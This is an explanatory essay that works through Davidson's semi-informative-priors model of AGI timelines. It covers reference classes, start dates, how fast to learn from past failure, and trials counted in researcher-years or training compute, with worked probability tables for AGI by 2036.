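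But a technology that could do nearly all human cognitive work would have a much larger impact than electricity. Davidson concedes that history may contain no development with an impact comparable to AGI's. In that case there would be no past frequency to measure, and the limit should presumably be lower than 1/130, though it is hard to say by how much. For this reason he finds the class only "somewhat informative", even though he believes a technology's impact is some evidence of how hard it is to develop.

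Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technologies themselves. The choice between counting zero, two or three past transformations fits that description well, so more facts about steam engines would probably not settle it.

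Davidson gives his other two classes less weight. He gets about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures. He sets an upper limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions, by checking how many transformative technologies the same method would predict across all of science.

### The range and what it does to the forecast

Davidson combines the four classes by judgement. He favours a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, preferably towards the higher end, and thinks anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. If he had to name one number, he would choose about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

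The central value of 1/300 is the same as the conservative estimate from the list of achievements. It is compatible with the limit of 1/130 and the figure of 1/170 from mathematics, but neither implies it. The central forecast therefore depends mainly on one judgement, that AI research began with about a one in four chance of producing AGI in its first century. In the supplement, Davidson says only that this "feels roughly right" as a conservative but plausible view.

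With one virtual success, a start in 1956 and calendar-year trials, different starting points have these consequences:

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 50 years | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by end of 2036, given none by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.52% |

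Davidson's preferred range gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036. He says that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of 3 in either direction. A factor of 3 alone would move a starting probability of 1/300 to anywhere from 1/900 to 1/100, which gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%.

For these dates the general rule simplifies to 16/(N + 79), which gives the last column. When N is in the thousands, the 79 hardly matters, and tripling the first-trial probability nearly triples the forecast. The 79 matters more when N is smaller, so a first-trial probability of 1/50 is six times as high as 1/300 but gives a forecast only about three times as high. The forecast cannot exceed 20%, whatever the first-trial probability.

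There is no comparable lower limit. Davidson concludes that a forecast much below 5% has to come from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, and cannot rest mainly on the failure to build AGI so far. Within this model, a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.5% because the field has promised so much for so long would need a reason that was already available in 1956.

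The top of the range has less support from the reference classes. In the forum discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson said he found it hard to think of any class that would justify more than 1/50. A very high starting probability can even lower the forecast for someone who thinks AGI may be impossible, because it makes the decades of failure surprising enough to be strong evidence of impossibility.

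The possibility that AGI cannot be built also affects the conversion from centuries to first-trial probabilities. Davidson points out, in a note to the edition on Open Philanthropy's old website, that a forecaster may already have allowed for it when judging the chance of success within a century. If the 25% allows for a 10% chance that AGI cannot be built, then the chance of success within a century if AGI is possible must be 27.8%, and the first-trial probability rises from 1/300 to 1/261.

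### Whether any class fits AGI

Reviewers suggested other reference classes to Davidson. One was ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Another was hard business problems. A third was the time between the first conception of a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Babbage to Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Others proposed treating AGI as a stage in a longer process, such as when machines can do 90% of present-day jobs or when the world economy reaches a certain size. Davidson was not sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

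Some start dates would give very different first-trial probabilities. Davidson lists flight with a period of 69 years, but measured from the ancient Greeks it took more than two thousand. A first-trial probability of 1/2,000 would lower the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.77%. Of the six ancient ambitions, people have achieved only the flight to the moon.

Davidson's method deals fairly with the ancient ambitions, although he does not spell this out. He counts only years of sustained research by a serious field, and the Greeks had no such field for flight, so most of the two thousand years would drop out. But the same rule is hard to apply to AGI, since people imagined artificial minds long before 1956 and AI research began with a handful of people. Whether those early years are more like the work of the Wright brothers or that of the Greeks is a matter of judgement, and it affects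 both the reference class and the start date.

Business problems and automation are harder to dismiss. If AGI arrives gradually, as software takes over one occupation after another, the history of automation may be a better guide than the history of physics. Davidson accepts a similar view when he cites Drexler as a reason for caution, but he uses it only to lower an estimate based on scientific breakthroughs.

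His reviewers also disagreed about how to weigh the classes he did use. Davidson trusts the mathematical conjectures least, because solving one is so unlike building AGI. Halpern thought they might tell us something about how often breakthroughs happen, but added that the rate depends heavily on what one calls a breakthrough. This was partly why he had very little confidence in any of the numbers. Hájek and Strasser objected that a draft estimate of 7.3% was far too precise for such a vague question and for inputs that rested on so many subjective choices.

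Davidson acknowledges that the classes depend on vague words, such as "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact", which would still apply if AGI meant something slightly easier or harder. A program that could do 90% of cognitive tasks would probably get the same 1/300 probability as one that could do virtually all of them, although it should arrive sooner.

Robin Hanson, an economist, objected to the kind of answer Davidson sought from such rough comparisons. Hanson opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers in which readers have to dig for them. Readers do have to dig for the reasons behind the 1/300, which are in a separate supplement. Hanson's main worry was that the framework leaves out too many important details. In Davidson's model, the chance that AGI first arrives in a given year is highest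 at the start and declines from then on. If the real distribution peaks somewhere in the middle, the two will differ most at their early ends. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a model to estimate a median date than to estimate the small chance of an early arrival, which is the report's main product.

A forecaster in 1956 who accepts the reference class's 25% chance of AGI within a century still has to decide how to distribute it over those years. Given no success in the first 64 years, spreading it evenly over the century gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036, and spreading it evenly over the second fifty years gives 8.6%. If all of it falls after 2036, the chance by 2036 is zero. The historical comparison doesn't determine which distribution is right, because eleven periods between 15 and 148 years long provide very little information about any particular sixteen-year window.

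In the report's discussion of alternative distributions, Davidson answers that other reasonable curves would change the result by less than a factor of 2, as long as they reflect the same views about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure. The 4.8% and the 8.6% roughly fit that claim. The zero does not, but it requires singling out the years before 2036 as especially unpromising, and Davidson thinks his isolated forecaster would have known too little in 1956 to justify that. This is a good defence of the model as a statement of ignorance, but a weaker one against Hanson, who doubted whether a model based on so little knowledge is useful for estimating small probabilities.

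A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explainer went further, calling the forecast "useless" rather than semi-informative. The commenter was willing to treat AI research as a series of attempts that either succeed or fail, but did not think that a "first trial" was clearly defined, let alone that it had a sensible probability that bears on all later trials.

In Davidson's procedure, the forecaster judges the chance of success over fifty or a hundred years, and the formula then gives the first-trial probability that fits that judgement. The forecaster therefore doesn't need an opinion on whether AGI would appear within a year of the Dartmouth workshop. The complaint is right that such an opinion would be odd, and Davidson agrees that the model gives the first few years too high a chance, since nobody could have built AGI in three. The model can also be read without trials, as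 a single curve over the total time that AGI will take.

So 1/300 is best understood as shorthand for a one in four chance within a century, and a critic who finds the first trial meaningless can dispute the one in four chance instead. Davidson said that much more data on it could be found and analysed. The most useful addition would be a list of research programmes chosen by their goals, before anyone knew whether they had succeeded.

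## Choosing the start date and the weight of past failure

Turning a one in four chance of AGI within a century into a forecast for 2036 requires choosing when the century starts. Davidson mostly uses 1956. He defines the start date as a time before which failure is almost no evidence about the chance of success afterwards. People may have pursued the goal long before then, provided their means were so poor that nobody should have expected them to succeed.

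### Five candidate dates

The argument for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work for as long as societies have existed, and AGI would automate all of it. By about 1650, philosophers had begun trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The first digital computer appeared in 1945, and AI became a research field in 1956.

The latest candidate, 2000, is roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Davidson defines this as $1 billion for 10^15 operations per second, his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain. On this view, the AI researchers of the 1970s failed because they lacked the hardware, so their failure is not evidence about what researchers can do with it.

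That is a reasonable argument, but it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to use. The date also depends heavily on the budget. With $1 million instead of $1 billion, and computing prices falling at their average rate since 1956, the date would move into the 2010s.

With one virtual success and every calendar year counted equally, the five dates give these chances of AGI by the end of 2036:

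| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The choice between 1945 and 1956 hardly matters. Moving from 1956 to 2000 matters a good deal at 1/50, where the forecast rises from 12% to 19%, but at 1/300 it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Even a forecaster who ignored every failure up to 2020 would reach only 5.1% at 1/300. (Late start dates have a larger effect when trials count researchers or computation, because both have grown so fast.)

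### Why an earlier start is the same as a lower starting probability

When v = 1, the forecast depends on N and the number of failures, n, only through their sum, so a year of failure has the same effect as raising N by one.

Davidson illustrates this with two forecasters. One gives the first trial a 1/10 chance of success and then sees ten failures, while the other starts at 1/20 and sees none. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance, and after ten more failures both will give 1/30. Because their beliefs about the unknown chance of success are now identical, they will update in the same way on any future evidence.

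Any start date is therefore equivalent to a 1956 start with a different first-trial probability. Starting in 1945 at 1/300 is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/311, and starting in 2000 at 1/300 is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/256. A shift of 44 years matters much less when N is 300 than when it is 50, which is why the rows of the table differ so much in their sensitivity to the start date.

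For other values of v, the failures before 1956 raise N by their number divided by v. The formula in a note in the edition on Open Philanthropy's old website multiplies by v instead, which is correct only when v = 1. At v = 0.5, a hundred earlier failures raise N by 200, but the note's formula gives 50.

A forecaster should choose the start date and the first-trial probability together, because the two inputs are interchangeable. The first-trial probability of 1/300 came from how long other fields took to reach major goals, measured from roughly when serious work began. A forecaster who counts AGI research from 1650, to include the philosophers, should also count work on flight from long before 1900. Starting in 2000, when the necessary hardware became affordable, would mean measuring flight from the first engine light enough to lift an aircraft, which would shorten the historical waits and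 raise the first-trial probability.

Davidson concludes that the start date makes little difference, but this holds only if the first-trial probability stays fixed and low. If the reasons for choosing a start date of 2000 also justify raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100, the forecast rises from 4.2% to 12%. He notes that his highest results come from combining a late start with a high first-trial probability. The two assumptions fit together naturally, since both follow from the belief that a lack of hardware was the main obstacle to AGI.

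### Discounting the distant past

The 0.2% for a start in 5000 BC comes from counting about 7,000 failures. Epoch AI points out that a model with a constant yearly chance is flawed because it makes AGI as likely in any given year of antiquity as in a year today. To correct for this, Davidson gives less weight to years with less activity. He tries three measures of activity and scales each so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

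| Measure used to weight each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/2 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Growth of the world economy | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Growth of French GDP per person | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, so each has on average 2% to 3% of the weight of a modern year. The forecast is then 1% to 7%, even for someone who started with Laplace's even odds. With v = 0.5, the range is 1% to 5%.

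French GDP per person is the proxy for technological progress because France has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in Roman and modern times. Davidson considers progress the most relevant of the three measures but the hardest to estimate. In ancient times, better technology often increased the population rather than income per person, so the figure of 139 is probably too low.

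A stronger reason to think all three counts are too high is that weighting years by general progress still assumes a given amount of progress was as likely to produce AGI in Roman Gaul as it is now. Without electricity or any theory of computation, that chance was almost zero, and failures that were certain in advance are no evidence about later attempts. By the definition of a start date, they should not count. This favours a date close to the first computers, and makes the 2.7% to 3.1% in the 1/300 column look like a cautious lower estimate.

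The same correction applies to 1650. Counting the years since then without weights gives 2.3% at 1/300, lower than any weighted result for a start more than six thousand years earlier. The unweighted figure therefore exaggerates how much starting in 1650 should lower the forecast.

### How fast to learn from failure

The parameter v determines how much each failure lowers the forecast. It represents how sure the forecaster was at the outset about how hard AGI would be. A large v concentrates the starting belief around the first-trial probability, so failures barely shift it. A very small v puts most of the belief near the extremes, where AGI is either very easy or very hard. A few decades of failure then rule out the first possibility, leaving only the belief that AGI is very hard.

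The second and third columns of the table below show how a yearly chance of AGI that starts at 1/100 changes. The other columns give the chance of AGI by 2036 if the start date is 1956.

| v | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
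| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Davidson chooses v by judging which of these updates looks reasonable. If the yearly chance is 1/100, fifty failures in a row are more likely than not, so they should not cut the estimate to a sixth of its value, as they do when v = 0.1. A hundred failures in a row have only a 37% chance, so they should lower the estimate by more than they do when v = 10, where it falls only from 1/100 to 1/110. He finds the updates at v = 1 the most reasonable, followed by those at 0.5, and would be surprised if many readers wanted a value far outside the range 0.5 to 2.

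He also gives some weight to the shape of the starting belief. He thinks the yearly chance is more likely to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000, which requires v to be at most 1. This is a fine distinction to draw by intuition, and he admits that such considerations don't persuade him much.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the report's reviewers, suggested basing the choice of v on something less intuitive, the similarity of the reference class's members. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of goals that were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use a large v. If it might belong to several classes that differ from one another and vary internally, v should be small.

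AGI looks like the second case, since the proposed comparisons range from mathematical conjectures to turning lead into gold. Davidson's list of achievements, taken alone, would suggest the opposite, because its longest period, 148 years, is only about ten times its shortest. With v = 1, the time by which success is 90% likely is about 81 times the time by which it is 10% likely. But the failures missing from the list would widen its spread, so they make both v and the first-trial probability uncertain.

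Choosing v = 0.5 instead of v = 1 has little effect on the 2036 forecast, and the table overstates that effect. A smaller v lowers the chance of success over the first century, so keeping that chance at one in four requires a higher first-trial probability. At v = 0.5 that probability is about 1/259, which gives a 2036 forecast of 3.9%, compared with 4.2% at v = 1.

The choice of v matters more over longer periods. Starting at 1/100, moving from v = 1 to v = 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. Starting at 1/300, the same change raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%. A reader with a firm opinion about such remote possibilities could use it to choose v, although Davidson says he has no strong intuitions about them.

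### What 64 years of failure prove

These results allow a test of Davidson's conclusion that past failure alone cannot justify a forecast below about 1% for 2036, even with a very early start date.

The table below compares the chance of success in the next sixteen years before and after the failures. The last column adds the 220 earlier trials from the harshest of the three weightings.

| First-trial probability | No failures | 64 failures | 284 failures |
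|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The 64 failures lower the forecast from 94% to 20% if the first-trial probability was 1/2, but by only a tenth of a percentage point if it was 1/1,000. The chance of 64 years without AGI was 94% if the first-trial probability was 1/1,000 and 61% if it was 1/100. Both values made this outcome likely, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

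Davidson's conclusion holds within his preferred ranges but can fail outside them. The simplest example is a model that counts every year since 5000 BC equally, in which past failure alone lowers every forecast to about 0.2%. His conclusion holds only because ancient years deserve so little weight.

A very small v can also produce a low forecast. At v = 0.05 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.9%. But someone who chose those values in 1956 would already have given a 72% chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years. Most of the pessimism comes from the prior and not from the failures since 1956, as Davidson says of low forecasts in general.

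The possibility that AGI cannot be built is a better counterexample, because past failure can turn an extreme optimist with only modest initial doubt into a near-total sceptic. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. They would have been 75% confident of AGI within sixteen years. By the end of 2020, they should be 94% sure that AGI is impossible and give it a 1.1% chance of arriving by 2036.

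Davidson treats such large shifts towards impossibility as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. With the same 20% initial weight on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300, that weight rises only to 23% and the forecast is 3.2%. His lesson therefore applies to people who expected a long wait from the beginning. Anyone who shared the highest hopes of the 1950s has reason to update much more on the failure since then.

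Failure also counts for more if AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose three remain, each started at even odds in 1956, and success in one is no evidence about the others. Each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance that all three do is 0.8%, rising to 22% by 2120. But a sceptic who uses this argument has to know that at least three achievements are still missing, and the isolated forecaster knows only that AGI has not arrived. The assumption of independence is also extreme. If researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 such achievements, the last three would have the same odds in this calculation as if they had completed none.

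## Counting researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years

The models described so far treat each calendar year since 1956 as one trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. But far more work now goes into AI each year than in 1956. About 22,400 people published AI research in 2019, while Davidson uses ten as a rough figure for 1956. Over the same period, the price of computation fell by a factor of about a hundred billion.

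Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. One counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year. The other counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. His central forecast for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computation. Epoch AI ranks these upward adjustments, together with the choice of reference classes, as the most important part of the framework.

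### Why a percentage and not a person

If each researcher-year counts as one trial, most of the trials fall within a short period. When trials are calendar years, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success rises from 10% after 33 years to 90% after about 2,700, an 81-fold increase in the number of trials. When trials are researcher-years and the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, the same 81-fold increase takes only 42 years, and half of the total probability falls within a 21-year period.

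The result is a spike in the probability of AGI. Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century would have to put 21 of those 25 percentage points in the last twenty years, from 2036 to 2056. Davidson objects that someone so uncertain about how hard AGI is to develop has no reason to think it much more likely to arrive after fifty years of research than after thirty or seventy.

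When trials are counted in researcher-years, each failure lowers the chance of success per researcher-year, but a growing field offsets this by adding more researcher-years each calendar year. With 11% annual growth, the chance of success in the next calendar year settles at about 10% and, strangely, stays there even after a million years without AGI.

Using a fixed researcher-year instead of a calendar year can raise or lower the forecast. Under Laplace's rule, it raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. For the forecaster with the one in four chance, it lowers the figure from 4.2% to about 3%, because most of the spike lies after 2036.

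Davidson also tried a unit between the two, a 1% increase in the number of researchers within a year. This unit allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers within a year but not from one year to the next. He found its results plausible but could not connect it to any simple theory of research.

### Jones's model of research

The percentage unit does have such a theory behind it. Davidson takes it from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of technology, then

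rate of progress in A = constant × number of researchers × A^φ.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as better instruments or software might. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first.

When φ is 1, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. This doesn't match the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. Jones therefore argued that φ must be below 1.

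The rest takes two lines of algebra. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = constant × R,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. The level of technology is therefore proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)). If φ is 0.5, for instance, A is proportional to R², and 1% more research raises A by 2.01%. Whatever the value of φ, as long as it is below 1, each 1% increase in total research raises technology by the same percentage.

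Davidson also assumes that every 1% increase in the level of AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that every 1% increase in total research also has a constant chance of producing AGI, which is the trial definition he wanted. If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would raise A by a fixed percentage, and it would be correct to define a trial as a fixed number of researcher-years and accept the resulting spike.

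The assumption about equal percentages is harder to test than the one about φ. Someone could instead assume that equal absolute increases in technology are equally likely to produce AGI. Each successive 1% increase would then be more likely to produce AGI, because it would be larger in absolute terms. Davidson rejects this because he doesn't think impressive breakthroughs become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. He also wants a forecast that reflects uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of effort. Both reasons are reasonable, but they are based on impressions of progress rather than data on A for artificial intelligence.

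The unit is a percentage increase in total research, so it also requires some research to have taken place before the start date. Davidson assumes that by 1956 the total was already growing at the same rate as the number of researchers. At 11% growth, the field would have begun with almost ten years' worth of work at its 1956 size. This is generous for a field that had only just been named, although earlier work on logic and computing might count towards it.

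### Converting researchers into year-equivalents

The first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to a calendar year, so it must be converted to the new unit. Davidson reasons that changing the unit should not affect the forecast if AI had grown like a typical research field, but that each calendar year should count for more if AI has grown faster.

For the typical field he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%. Each year of AI research therefore adds about 11/4.3, or 2.6, times as much in percentage terms as a year in a typical field, so it counts as 2.6 *year-equivalents*.

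The general rule then works as before, with year-equivalents in place of years. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 become n = 164 failures, and the sixteen years to the end of 2036 become m = 41 further trials. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

41/(300 + 164 + 41 − 1) = 41/504 = 8.1%.

(With compounding, the exact conversion is nearer 2.5, which brings the answer down to Davidson's 7.9%.)

Counting more failures lowers the chance of success per trial, but not by enough to offset the additional future trials. The table shows the forecast for 2036 at different growth rates of AI research, for each of four first-trial probabilities per calendar year. The last column uses a growth rate of 8.6% a year for typical fields instead of 4.3%.

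| Yearly growth in AI research | Starting at 1/1,000 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/50 | Starting at 1/300, typical growth 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% | 7.6% |
| Calendar-year trials, for comparison | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% | 4.2% |

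Fast growth in the number of researchers raises the forecast proportionally most for people who started out sceptical. Moving from calendar years to researchers growing at 11% a year more than doubles the forecast if the first-trial probability is 1/1,000, but raises it by only a third if that probability is 1/50. No constant growth rate can raise the forecast above 20%, because faster growth increases past failures and future trials in the same proportion, and the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 are a fifth of the eighty from 1956 to 2036.

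A field that speeds up could in principle escape that limit, but an acceleration in 2020 has little effect by 2036. Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research to date, and that total takes time to reflect faster growth in the number of researchers. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, if the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards, the forecast for AGI by 2036 is 9.7%, the same as if growth had been 16% throughout. The forecasts match because the field that accelerates has fewer failed trials by 2020 but also fewer trials between 2020 and 2036, and these effects roughly cancel.

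### How fast AI research grew, and how fast other fields did

Davidson found no direct count of AI researchers over time, so he based his 11% on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which grew by 11.4% a year over two decades according to the *AI Index* of 2019. Other indicators give widely different rates. Attendance at the largest conferences rose by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. In OECD data, AI publications grew by 9% a year since 1980 but only 3% a year over the last ten years of the series. Assuming there were ten researchers in 1956, the 22,400 researchers in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year, while Tencent's estimate of 200,000 implies 17%.

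At 1/300, these rates give forecasts from 3% to 11%. The top of that range depends on treating a few years of crowded conferences as typical of the field's whole history, which seems wrong. The middle three rates, 9%, 13% and 17%, are a better guide and suggest a forecast of about 7% to 10%, if 4.3% is the right comparison.

That comparison is the weaker half of the conversion. The 4.3% describes American research as a whole, in which large and mature fields dominate. Davidson notes that the total could grow by 4.3% even if a few big fields grew by 1% and many small ones by 8%, in which case a randomly chosen field would be growing much faster than the total. He takes 8.6% as an alternative because it is near the top of the range for individual fields, and it lowers the central forecast to 5.1%. (The heading of his table for this case wrongly says 4.3%.)

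He says the right figure would be the average growth of the research efforts behind the 1/300. He did not estimate it, but there is reason to think it was high. The achievements on his list came from young, growing fields. Nuclear physics, for example, went from a few laboratories in 1930 to a vast wartime project by 1945. If such efforts typically grew by 11% a year, the same rate as AI research, each year would count as one year-equivalent and the forecast would return to 4.2%.

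Davidson acknowledges that someone who chose the first-trial probability with fast-growing fields in mind has already allowed for the growth and should give more weight to calendar years. He says he tried to avoid doing this, but the list of achievements doesn't show how many people worked on each one, so it is hard to see how he or anyone else could be sure he succeeded. It is safer to treat 8% as the upper part of a range that begins at about 4%.

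The conversion also assumes that φ is the same in AI as elsewhere. If φ were 0.5 in AI and zero in the typical field, each 1% of additional AI research would produce twice as much progress, and the forecast would rise to about 11%. If the values were swapped, it would fall to 5%. Duplicated work is less of a problem. Researchers working in parallel often repeat one another's efforts, but adjusting for this lowers estimated progress in AI and the typical field alike, so the ratio between them stays the same.

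Rapid growth in the field also suggests a higher probability of AGI, because people and money tend to enter a field when earlier research has succeeded. Davidson lists ignoring this evidence as a drawback of all his researcher-based units, which treat new researchers only as additional effort. To use the evidence, though, the isolated forecaster would need some idea of why people were joining.

The number of researchers cannot grow forever. Once it levels off, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total, so trials defined as percentage increases become steadily rarer. Davidson considers a case in which the field grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same size. As of 1956, the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is then 41%, compared with about 0.02% when trials are calendar years. He finds this convenient for people who want to put more probability on very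 long waits. It is also a reason not to use the percentage unit for dates far beyond the period of rapid growth.

### Counting the largest training run

The other new unit is based on the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train systems with more computation. A trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Davidson would have preferred to count the total computation used in all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. He also tried counting falls in the price of computation, but dropped this because it leaves out growth in spending.

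The argument for a percentage is the same as before, except that training compute replaces total research in Jones's model. This version also requires an exchange rate between research and compute. Davidson defines this rate, X, so that one doubling of total research is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of the largest training run.

Davidson estimates X from an OpenAI study of progress on ImageNet, a standard test in which programs classify photographs. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If research was growing by 11% a year, total research roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research did as much as about 5.5 doublings of computation. He uses X = 5.

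An X of 5 makes a doubling of computation worth only a fifth of a doubling of research. Computation can still account for a large share of progress, because training compute has doubled far more often than total research.

Later studies found faster algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the computation needed for a given result on ImageNet halved about every nine months, compared with about fifteen in OpenAI's figures. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. It also found that growth in computation had contributed more than better algorithms. These rates imply an X of 9 or 10 if research grew by 11% a year, and still about 5 if it grew by 21%, as conference attendance did.

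Once X is chosen, computation can be converted into year-equivalents. Research in a typical field grows 4.3% a year, so it doubles about every 16.5 years. A tenfold increase in computation is 3.3 doublings. At X = 5, those are worth two thirds of a doubling of research, or about 11 year-equivalents.

Davidson starts counting from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price had fallen by eleven factors of ten, and the largest training run he considers, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these make 17.7 factors of ten, or about 193 year-equivalents of failure. (The dollar is an arbitrary starting point, but Davidson reports that $100 would add only about two percentage points to the forecast.)

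For the years to 2036, he assumes that the price falls by another factor of 100. He then considers two levels of spending on the largest training run. The lower is $100 million, a level that developers passed within a few years. The higher is $100 billion, from the top of a tentative forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. The lower figure implies 3.3 further factors of ten, or 37 year-equivalents, and a forecast of

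37/(300 + 193 + 37 − 1) = 37/529 = 7.0%.

Spending of $100 billion implies 6.3 factors of ten, or 69 year-equivalents. The same formula then gives 12.3%. Davidson reports this as 12% in one place and 13% in another, and the heading of his table for it mistakenly has $100 million instead of $100 billion.

| X | Year-equivalents for a tenfold increase in compute | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 million | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 billion |
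|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 11 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

A low X can raise the forecast substantially even when the first-trial probability is small. With X = 1 and spending of $100 billion, a first-trial probability of 1/3,000 gives a forecast of 8.1%, compared with 0.52% when trials are calendar years. Raising X to 5 lowers the forecast to 2.1%.

A forecaster who assumes that someone will spend $100 billion on a training run is implicitly using some evidence about how well AI works, which the method is supposed to exclude. Davidson points out that nobody would spend that much unless earlier, cheaper runs had produced impressive, profitable systems.

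### What X leaves out

In the table, a higher X means a lower chance of AGI. Faster algorithmic progress raises X, so it makes AGI less likely, although one would expect it to bring AGI closer.

Davidson fixes the value of a doubling of AI research in advance by equating it with a doubling of research in a typical field. Faster algorithmic progress can then only lower the estimated value of a doubling of computation. One could just as well fix the value of a doubling of computation and infer from the same progress that AI research is unusually productive, which would raise the researcher-based forecast. The ImageNet study measures the ratio between the two values, which doesn't determine which one to hold fixed. The later, higher estimates of X are therefore a poor argument for lowering the forecast to 4.4%.

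The ratio X may also not be constant. It is the percentage gain in AI technology from 1% more research divided by the percentage gain from 1% more computation, which economists would call a ratio of elasticities. (A note in the older edition inverts this fraction.) Davidson concedes that X is constant only if research and computation can substitute for each other in a particular, convenient way. If a thousand researchers with no computers would achieve almost nothing, X depends on how much of each the field already has, and a figure from ImageNet in the 2010s may not hold in the 2030s.

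Each unit also counts only one input, although the definition of X implies that both contribute. Davidson suggests a combined unit as future work. A rough version adds the year-equivalents from research and computation, using his inputs. This gives 164 + 193 = 357 failures up to 2020, and 41 + 37 = 78 further trials by 2036 with the lower spending. The forecast is then about 11%, or 14% with spending of $100 billion.

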